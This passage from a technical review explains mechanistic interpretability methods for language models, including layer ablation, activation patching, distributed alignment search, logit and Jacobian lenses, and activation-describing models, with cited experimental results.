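$$h + g(h) + f\big(h + g(h)\big)$$

The two are nearly equal if neither layer's output depends much on the other's. Deleting the first layer, by contrast, always loses $f(h)$.

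In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer and swapped each neighbouring pair in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions, which suggests that these layers add something useful but don't need a strict order. Removing or moving the first layer, however, was catastrophic. They think this layer acts as an extension of the token embedding, so without it every later layer receives unfamiliar input. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

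They attribute the robustness of the middle layers to residual connections, which let a network behave like a collection of shallower networks whose outputs add up. On this view, deleting a layer does little damage because the other networks in the collection are unaffected. This kind of redundancy doesn't require later layers to respond to the deletion, though it can exist alongside self-repair. Comparing the later layers' contributions before and after the deletion would show which of the two limits the damage.

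### Why a small drop doesn't show that a layer is unused

Developers sometimes use layer pruning, the permanent removal of layers, to reduce the computation a model needs. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers. This had little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but harmed its maths. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar gap on tasks that require written reasoning. The gap remains after realistic amounts of further training, and earlier methods that closed part of it typically needed billions of tokens.

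The type of test probably accounts for some of this difference. A multiple-choice answer may depend on one predicted token, while a written solution depends on hundreds. If a pruned model got each token right 99% of the time and any error made the solution wrong, only about 13% of its 200-token solutions would be correct. The skipping results for future tokens don't capture this effect because they hold the text fixed. During generation, a late layer that changes a 7 to an 8 changes the context for every later token. If developers retrain a model after pruning it, good performance shows that the remaining layers could learn to do without the removed ones, but the original model may still have used them.

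A drop of zero is ambiguous even on a perfectly chosen test. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and the component $x$ normally equals $u$. Suppose a researcher sets $x$ to zero. The output stays the same if

$$f(x,u) = -x$$

because the later computation always cancels $x$, and $y$ is 0 either way. The output also stays the same if $f$ is a backup that adds nothing as long as $x$ equals $u$, but adds $u$ itself when $x$ has any other value. In the first network, $x$ really has no net influence on the output. In the second, $x$ supplies the whole output on every ordinary run, and the ablation hides this completely.

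The disagreement about opposition and backups therefore affects how to interpret a small drop after removing a layer. The drop accurately measures the layer's net effect in the intact model if later layers were already cancelling most of its contribution, but it understates what the layer normally does if a backup took its place. Backups can also be hard to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that, while the main component is intact, a perfectly inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing.

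Researchers can test for a backup by removing a layer and its suspected backup together, or by ablating the layer while holding later components at their clean outputs. When Gupta and colleagues held the main backup heads of Pythia 12B fixed, the damage from removing the retrieval heads rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Freezing can also mislead, because a later component that offset part of the removed signal keeps subtracting after the signal is gone. In the toy network, removing layer 2's attention output while holding layer 3's MLP at −1 lowers the output by 3, to −1. This drop matches the attention sublayer's direct contribution but overstates how much the clean output depended on it.

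## Why a causally important layer may not explain a behaviour

Patching one residual state can completely change a model's answer on many prompts without explaining the behaviour. The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and may hold many variables, and the patch replaces all of them at once.

If a researcher runs a model on 17 + 25 and replaces the last token's late-layer state with the one from 30 + 47, the model may answer 77. It could be adding column by column or looking up pairs of numbers in a table. To tell these methods apart, the researcher needs an intervention that would produce different outputs under each. In column addition, 17 + 25 carries a one and 30 + 47 doesn't, so replacing only the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, whereas a lookup table has no carry to replace.

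### Position or letter

Mueller and colleagues apply this reasoning to multiple-choice questions in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They hypothesize that a model first finds the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter at that position. In one of their prompts, the model is told that a box is brown and must choose its colour from A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown). The answer is D, in position 4.

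A researcher can patch a vector from a second prompt into this run. If the vector carries only the position, the model should output the letter at that position in this run's list of choices. If it carries the letter, the model should output the letter from the second prompt, even if that letter isn't among this run's choices. The table shows the predicted outputs for three possible second prompts.

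| Second prompt | Its own answer | Output if the vector carries the position | Output if the vector carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice in position 2 | B | B | B |
| Choices lettered Q, R, S, T | T | D | T |
| Both changes | R | B | R |

A researcher who only reordered the choices would see B and could not tell which variable had moved. Changing the letters as well distinguishes the two hypotheses.

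A vector may also carry both variables. Under the hypothesized algorithm, the letter comes after the position, so a full patch would produce R and hide that it had also transferred the position. Each full patch produces one output, which can match B or R but not both, so a single vector's scores for position and letter can't add up to more than 100% on prompts of the third kind. Showing that the vector carries both variables requires transferring one without the other.

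### Interchange intervention accuracy

The benchmark's causal-variable track turns this into a score. The researcher writes the hypothesized algorithm as a causal model $\mathcal{H}$ with named variables, and pairs one variable $X$ with a set of features $\Pi$ of a vector inside the language model $\mathcal{N}$. For each pair of a base prompt $b$ and a counterfactual prompt $c$, both models run on $b$ with $X$ or $\Pi$ set to its value from $c$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree:

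$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(b,c) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\right]$$

The benchmark leaves out prompts that the language model gets wrong without any intervention.

In the simplest method, $\Pi$ is the full vector. Researchers can also learn a mask that selects some of the vector's standard dimensions, or apply a mask to the rarely active features of a sparse autoencoder.

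Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns new directions for the variable. Let the columns of $V$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of unit length, and let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the vectors from the two prompts. The patched vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + VV^{\top}(h_c - h_b)$$

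This replaces the content of a $k$-dimensional subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If $k$ equals the full width, it is an ordinary full patch. Gradient descent adjusts $V$, but not the language model, until the patched outputs match the causal model's predictions. The researcher then measures accuracy on held-out pairs. The researcher can find the size of the subspace by trying several values, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes, or learn it along with the directions, as in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

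The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The science questions are the easy ARC set, and the city tasks are to name a city's continent, country or language.

| Model and variable | Full vector | DAS | Masked dimensions | Masked autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, object colours, letter | 61 (100) | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) |
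| Gemma 2 2B, object colours, position | 44 (77) | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, object colours, letter | 35 (99) | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | – |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, object colours, position | 49 (99) | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, object colours, letter | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, object colours, position | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) |
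| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions, letter | 68 (100) | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions, position | 47 (72) | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, city's continent | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, city's country | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, city's language | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carry in addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

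At its best layer, the full vector is an excellent mediator for the answer letter, perhaps because some vectors carry little else that affects the answer, so moving the whole vector does no harm. The full vector does worse on position in Gemma and Llama, even at the best layer. In Qwen, however, one layer's full vector scores 99% on position, so a whole vector can sometimes isolate an intermediate variable.

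The averages may be low because a layer carries several variables at once, or because it does not yet carry the variable being tested. DAS scores much higher across the same layers, which suggests that the first cause is a large part of the problem. Mueller and colleagues give the same explanation for the multiple-choice results.

The city tasks show most clearly why a full patch fails. Half the base prompts ask about the attribute the researcher is trying to change, so the answer should change. The other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A patch that transfers everything about the second city gets only the first half right, while a patch that transfers nothing gets only the second half right. Both score about 50%, close to the full vector's averages of 47% to 53% in Llama, so this score can't distinguish a vector full of relevant information from an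 irrelevant one.

No method found good evidence of a carry variable. In Gemma, DAS scored 35% at its best layer, the same as the full vector. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

### Sparse autoencoders and local regions

Autoencoder features did worse than DAS on almost every task, and usually worse than a mask on the vector's standard dimensions. This is disappointing for features trained to separate concepts, but the comparison favours DAS because DAS learns its directions from the hypothesized variable. An autoencoder trains on unlabelled vectors, and only the mask over its features uses the hypothesis. Autoencoders can also reveal concepts that no one thought to look for, as Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey, but this track doesn't test that ability.

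Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, tried another unsupervised unit. They divide the space of residual states into regions, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and a few directions $W_k$ along which states in that region vary:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \epsilon$$

Here $z_k$ gives a state's coordinates within the region and $\epsilon$ is noise. As with autoencoders, a learned mask selects the parts that match the variable. On the continent task, regions scored 85.7% in Gemma and 81.6% in Llama, slightly above DAS at 84.2% and 81.1%. On answer position, regions scored much lower than DAS, with 80.2% against 92.0% in Gemma and 70.5% against 91.7% in Llama. Shafran and colleagues measured their own method on the benchmark's validation data but took the other scores from the benchmark's paper, so differences of a point or less mean little.

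A more informative follow-up test let the mask select only the centres in Gemma. Accuracy on the city attributes barely changed, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Apparently, a city's continent determines which general region the state is in, while the position of an answer is a smaller variation within that region. Two variables in the same layer can therefore take quite different forms, and a single score for the layer doesn't show the difference.

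One team entered the causal-variable track of the 2025 shared task with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through a nonlinear function during training, and the other also adds a small MLP. In Llama, the simpler version raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language, and the version with the MLP did about equally well. For the carry, the simpler version scored 53% and ordinary DAS scored 54%. Arad and colleagues welcome these gains but warn that a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

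### The case for whole vectors

A full patch avoids that risk because it has no trained parts. The researcher chooses a layer and a position, then inserts a vector that the model itself produced. Trying many layers and reporting the best still allows some overfitting, but far less than fitting directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a learned direction can mislead. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For input $x$, its three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the input.

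Let the base input be 1 and the counterfactual input 5. Patching the first unit, the second unit or both leaves the output at 1. Now patch along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(1,0,1) + vv^{\top}(4,0,4) = (3,2,1)$$

The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had moved the signal. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected first unit and uses it to switch on the second unit, which is never active in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

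This can easily happen in an MLP's hidden layer. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first in indirect-object identification prompts. The table shows how much each patch at layer 8 (counting from zero) reduced the model's preference for the right name, and how often the model then chose the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

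| Patched | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, yet one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. The residual direction behaved very differently. It kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal, and patching the whole state also worked. (No part of the residual state is disconnected from everything later, so here "disconnected" means ignored by the queries of three important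 attention heads.)

Makelov and colleagues argue that residual states are less prone to the illusion. Information can bypass an MLP through the residual connection, but every update at a position passes through that position's residual state.

They also connect dormant pathways to model editing. A rank-one edit of an MLP, such as ROME, has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one hidden direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite scores all fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that is not involved in recalling the fact. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues found that an edit's success is little evidence of where a fact is stored.

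### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary along directions that have no effect through later weights, so a good representation can also have a disconnected part.

They apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. After they remove its disconnected part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test appears to reject this correct explanation only because they don't rescale the remaining direction to unit length, as a patch along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because this network has only one output and the connected parts of both directions point the same way. The small example therefore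 illustrates the dormant pathway but is a poor test of methods for detecting it.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, because DAS reached about 85% in their earlier work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component can matter without changing the answer alone, since three components with effects of this size would change it together.

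Makelov and colleagues also reported dormant pathways in GPT-2 XL's factual recall, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to reproduce one known answer and would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups agree about where the name-order information is. Wu and colleagues' learned direction had an accuracy of 11% in the residual state entering layer 8, 48% in the attention output, 4% in the MLP and 69% in the residual state leaving the layer. Attention therefore evidently adds most of the information. No single attention head scored above zero, which suggests that the heads carry the information jointly.

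Patching the whole component is a useful check on a learned direction. If the direction has a large effect but the full patch has none, the direction may depend on a dormant pathway. It could also belong to a real pair of signals that normally cancel, and the full patch can't distinguish the two cases. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that such pairs exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

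### When the alignment method can fit anything

DAS can only rotate a vector before choosing which coordinates to swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead allow any reversible transformation of the vector. They prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different hidden states, and that every possible output can be produced from some state in each layer.

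If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently flexible transformation can identify the two inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which reached 100% accuracy on indirect-object identification in language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement during training. This partly supports using DAS, but rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also learn part of the task.

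The flexible method failed when the training and test prompts used different names. Tests with new names and with randomly initialised models are therefore valuable controls. The shared task's nonlinear methods need both controls before we can treat their gains as discoveries about Llama.

Even a perfect and genuine match between a subspace and a variable may need further analysis. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a perfect match for a variable encoding whether one word entails another, but the subspace turned out to consist of representations of the words' identities. Like the full vector, a much smaller subspace can therefore contain several variables.

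### What a layer contains and what it causes

Linear probes and activation patching can lead to very different conclusions about the same layer. Huang and Chang (2025) found this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. The model has one token for each image patch, and its answer comes from an extra summary token.

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
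|---|---|---|
| Object | Probes read the count poorly, but patching can change the answer | Probes are over 90% accurate, but patching has no effect |
| Summary | Probes are about 90% accurate, but patching has no effect | Patching changes the answer |

In one test, Huang and Chang used two images that shared one object, one of which also contained a second object. They took the middle-layer state of the shared object's token from the two-object image and inserted it at the same place in the one-object image. The model then answered 2, although the visible content at that place had not changed, so the token must have carried something about the rest of the image. But when they patched from a three-object image into a one-object image, the answer rose only to 2, so the token did not carry a full count.

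The architecture explains part of the mismatch. An object token can't affect the answer once attention has stopped moving information out of it, even if the token encodes the count accurately. If the summary token is patched in the middle layers, attention in later layers can still undo the patch by writing the original image's count into that token.

The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is harder to interpret because the probes had only about 750 training images for ten possible counts, and each vector has 768 dimensions. A larger dataset or a nonlinear probe might have recovered more. The high accuracy in the final layers doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a variable can be easy to read from a vector that no longer influences the answer.

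## How researchers read a layer and search inside it

A probe can only detect a variable that the researcher has already chosen, but other tools turn a residual state into words without a hypothesis. As with probes, a concept that these tools find may not affect the model's answer, so researchers check the readings by intervening on the model.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. A residual state $h$ goes in, and the researcher skips all later layers and applies only the last normalization and the output matrix:

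$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

The method produces a probability for every vocabulary item, and the researcher reads the top few. Geva and colleagues used it to find "Marvel" and "Stark" at the last token of "Iron Man". It needs no training, but it works less well in earlier layers, where a concept may lie along a different direction from the one the output matrix uses.

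The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a learned matrix $A_l$ and offset $b_l$ for each layer. The researcher replaces $h$ with $A_l h + b_l$ before applying the same two steps. Training adjusts both so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

That training target is also a limitation. If a model computes "Texas" on the way to answering "Austin", a tuned lens scores best by predicting "Austin" as early as possible. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step.

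To check a reading from either lens, a researcher can change the state along the direction for one word $w$, let the later layers recompute, and see whether the answer changes as expected. That direction is $W_U[w]$ for the logit lens and $A_l^{\top}W_U[w]$ for the tuned lens, ignoring normalization.

A failed reading is weak evidence that a state lacks information. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf could steer the model to the right answer even though the logit lens almost never ranked that answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. A small neural-network probe recovered the answer in five of those ten cases. Scoring may explain part of the gap between steering and the lens, because steering usually counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens was scored on one particular token.

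### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens to find what a state tends to make the model say, now or later. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Here it gives the change in each entry of a final-layer state per unit change in each entry of the state at layer $l$. They average it over about a thousand prompts, over positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

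$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens then decodes $J_l h$ instead of $h$. Suppose a stream has two dimensions and the layers above always move the content of the first into the second, so that a state of $(1, 0)$ ends as $(0, 1)$. The logit lens gives the word for the first dimension, whereas the Jacobian lens applies the move before decoding and gives the word for the second. Averaging over prompts removes much of what the model does with a concept in one prompt and keeps its general tendency to put the concept into words.

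To test a reading, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside a state. Let $V$ hold the lens directions of the old and new words, let $c = V^{+}h$ be the state's coordinates along them ($V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and let $\sigma$ swap the two coordinates. The edited state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. After researchers swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model named rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

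This success is partly built into the method, because the lens directions are derived from effects on output words. Comparing them with the rest of the state is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues took vectors that represent whole concepts and split each into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet swaps with it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of the same size with the remainder. A small, readable part of the state therefore has most of the effect, at least for naming a concept.

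The readable part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in residual states. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the basic lens covers only concepts that are single tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to positions whose gradients corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar states, fits a Jacobian to each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably.

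### One word, readable in two places

Reading a layer and editing it can give different results even for a simple question. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gave Gemma 3 4B prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, and the logit lens did so from a median of layer 22. "Texas" also became readable at the last token, shortly before "Austin".

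In the Dallas example, swapping "Texas" for "California" at the city token made the model answer "Sacramento", while the same swap at the last token made it answer "California". Across 40 pairs of U.S. cities, swapping the state at the city token produced the new capital in 92% of pairs, compared with at most 8% at the last token. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state's name at the city token and does not use the copy at the last token.

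The positive result at the city token is convincing, but the negative one is less secure. In late layers, the Jacobian direction for a word becomes similar to the direction that makes the model say that word. A strong edit at the last token may therefore make the model output "California" directly, hiding whatever else it would have done with the word.

The lens can also fail on tasks where the state does affect the output. Swaps along lens directions worked at most 7% of the time for antonyms and English–French translation, while copying the whole state from a matched prompt worked 80% of the time for antonyms and 88% for translation. Zahedi and colleagues found that the lens did worse on words with many meanings, probably because averaging over contexts blurs those meanings.

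The best direction also depends on what the edit is for. The logit-lens direction made the last token produce a chosen word for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, while the Jacobian direction reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 onwards. The Jacobian direction was better for replacing a country at its own token so that the model would derive a different capital. It succeeded in 73% of pairs at layer 20, compared with 2% for the logit-lens direction.

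### Patching a state into another prompt

Patchscopes, a method Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, reads a state by having the model generate text from it. The researcher takes a state from one prompt, inserts it into a second prompt designed to bring out its content, and lets the model continue. The second prompt might contain a pattern such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ?", with the state inserted at the question mark. The model's next word is the reading. If the second prompt instead lists people and places with short descriptions, the model can write a phrase about the inserted state.

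Patchscopes uses activation patching to insert a state into a second prompt, and the researcher reads the generated text as a description of that state. The second prompt may also influence the text, so a sensible control is to insert states from unrelated prompts and see whether the description changes. To find out whether the original run used the described concept, the researcher still has to edit the state in that run. Patchscopes doesn't provide a direction for this edit, so the researcher needs one from another source, such as the difference between the states of two prompts.

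### Models trained to describe activations

A model trained for this task does better than one without that training. Karvonen and colleagues developed activation oracles, which take a state and a question about it and answer in words. Training them requires examples where the researcher already knows what the state should contain.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement by training two models together:

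1. A verbalizer receives the state in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs.
2. A reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original state.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a good reconstruction, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor.

Both start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of the text that produced each state. After full training, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the states.

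The reward does not require the text to be true. The descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king when the original text mentioned only his dynasty. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Variance is also an imperfect measure, because it weights directions by their size rather than by their effect on the output. If a reconstruction misses 30% of the variance, that 30% could in principle include the few per cent that control what the model reports.

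Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description causally. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. The result supports the claim that the state carried a plan, but it doesn't test most of the description's other details.

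*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trains a model to take a direction and produce example texts that should activate it strongly, instead of an explanation. Anyone can check a text by running the original model on it and comparing the resulting state with the direction. A version built with Qwen3.6-27B matched unseen states better than either a search through existing text or a natural language autoencoder, and its texts activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held back from training. This check removes the problem of invented details, but it shows only what activates a direction, not whether the direction affects the answer.

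### Are whole layers still hard to interpret?

These tools weaken the claim that a whole layer is opaque. A researcher can now get a list of words or a paragraph from one state and, for some words, change the corresponding concept while leaving most of the state alone. But other objections from the survey by Mueller and colleagues remain. A description doesn't show how the layer computed a concept, and patching the full state still replaces everything in it. An edit along one lens direction is more selective, but the mediator is then that direction rather than the layer.

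*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a move at Anthropic away from seeking a complete account of neural networks and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers the translation of internal activity into text tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Researchers can use far less reliable readings because they can test them as hypotheses, whereas a monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has checked.

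### From whole states to two directions

To find out how a layer takes part in a computation, researchers still have to search inside it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports such a search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions. The model had to name the larger of two two-digit numbers or the largest of three.

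The researchers replaced the winning number with one smaller than the rest. For example, the clean prompt might contain 99 and 61, and the corrupted prompt 12 and 61. Inserting a clean vector into the corrupted run should give 99 if the vector carries the winning value, or 12 if it carries only the winner's position. Successful patches gave 12, so the model apparently finds the position of the largest number and then looks up the number there.

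In the coarse pass, researchers inserted clean residual states one layer and one token at a time. When only the first number differed between the prompts, patching the full state at the second number after layer 13 never gave the predicted answer, but patching it after layer 14 did in 82.5% of cases. Information about the first number must therefore reach this position in layer 14.

Next, they patched the 28 attention heads of that layer. Head 14 had by far the largest effect on the two-number task, and it attends to the first number regardless of its value. This step identified the component that moves the information, but not how the information is encoded.

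They then looked for directions inside the states, partly with distributed alignment search, the subspace method from the previous section. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the predicted answer, judged by its first digit and by the whole number.

| Patched vector | Position | Number that differs | First digit | Whole number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state after layer 13 | First number | First | 7.2% | 0.3% |
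| One direction in that state | First number | First | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Full state after layer 14 | Second number | First | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Two directions in layer 14, before the MLP | Second number | First | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Full state after layer 14 | Second number | Second | 98.5% | 11.5% |
| Two directions in layer 14, before the MLP | Second number | Second | 94.8% | 94.0% |

Patching two directions at the second number has almost the same effect on the first digit as patching the full state, and it avoids a side effect. Qwen reads numbers digit by digit, and the patched state sits at the last digit, so a full patch can copy that digit too. With 71 and 89 in the clean prompt and 71 and 52 in the corrupted one, the predicted answer is 52, but the full patch gave 59, which ends in the 9 from 89.

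The first two rows need more caution. A learned direction that works where the full vector fails could be using a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments. That is less likely here because the direction's value rises steadily with the size of the number, a second training run found nearly the same direction (cosine 0.99), and a known head carries the same quantity onwards. Hindupur and colleagues still acknowledge that the method may have found shortcuts.

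The researchers also identified 12 individual MLP neurons, six each in layers 14 and 15, that help compare the two numbers. Those in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of the numbers, and some of those in layer 15 combine the results into a comparison that holds across the whole range. Preventing these 12 neurons from responding greatly weakened the effect of patching the two directions, which no one could have predicted from the layer-level trace or the head-level results.

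With three numbers, the search also covered the last token, from which the model answers. The measure for this token was position recovery, a normalized logit difference between the predicted answer and the corrupted prompt's normal answer. When the full state was patched after layers 18 to 22, average recovery rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55. The architecture guarantees a recovery of 1 after the last layer, so the finding is where recovery jumped and by how much.

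Patching layer 20's heads one by one then pointed to a head that attends to the position of the largest number. The researchers also computed the top two principal components of the layer-20 states, the directions along which those states vary most. Patching these two dimensions gave the same recovery as patching all 3,584. Because the components came from separate prompts, without any training on patched answers, this result is less open to the shortcut objection than one from a learned direction would be. It shows a compact code for the largest number's position, but Hindupur and colleagues leave open how the head finds that position and how later layers use the code to retrieve the number.

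### What a coarse first pass can miss

Patching the first number's full state after layer 13 scored 7.2%, while patching the direction inside it scored 94.0%. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring layers would have discarded that state. A whole vector may score low only because the patch also moved something that interfered, so it is worth testing a suspected variable inside a low-scoring layer before ruling the layer out.

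Researchers can also miss effects spread over many layers. If ten sublayers each add 0.3 to a logit difference and the researcher follows up only effects above 0.5, the search misses all ten, although together they may add 3. Patching a window of layers together or using a greedy search can reveal the total.

Heads with opposing effects can cancel each other out within a sublayer, so it helps to compute gradient estimates for the heads in low-scoring sublayers too. Effects can also cancel across prompts, when a component improves performance on half of them and harms it on the rest. Hindupur and colleagues ranked layer 14's heads in the three-number task by their average absolute effect over three orderings of the numbers, which prevents a head's positive and negative effects from canceling.

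Some components have an effect only when other clean information is restored with them. According to Hindupur and colleagues, patching a single head into a corrupted stream does almost nothing, so they also restored other clean information at the same position and used that restoration alone as the baseline. This isn't true in every case, since one direction in head 14's output changed 46% of the two-number answers without the added restoration. But a search that patched components only one at a time could have missed heads that have an effect only in combination.

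The choice of which prompts to contrast can hide a mechanism completely. Patching the full state at the second number after layer 13 scores 0% when the prompts differ in the first number and 98% when they differ in the second. The choice of which answer to score matters just as much. In the example with 99, 61 and 12, a researcher who counted only restored answers of 99 would have recorded every successful patch as a failure. Researchers can guard against this by reading some of the patched outputs and varying one property of the prompt at a time. Hindupur and colleagues also tested each direction on pairs in which its own number stayed the same, where a selective direction should have no effect.

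Even a search that avoids all these problems may find only one of several routes to the answer. Hindupur and colleagues claim that their directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them.
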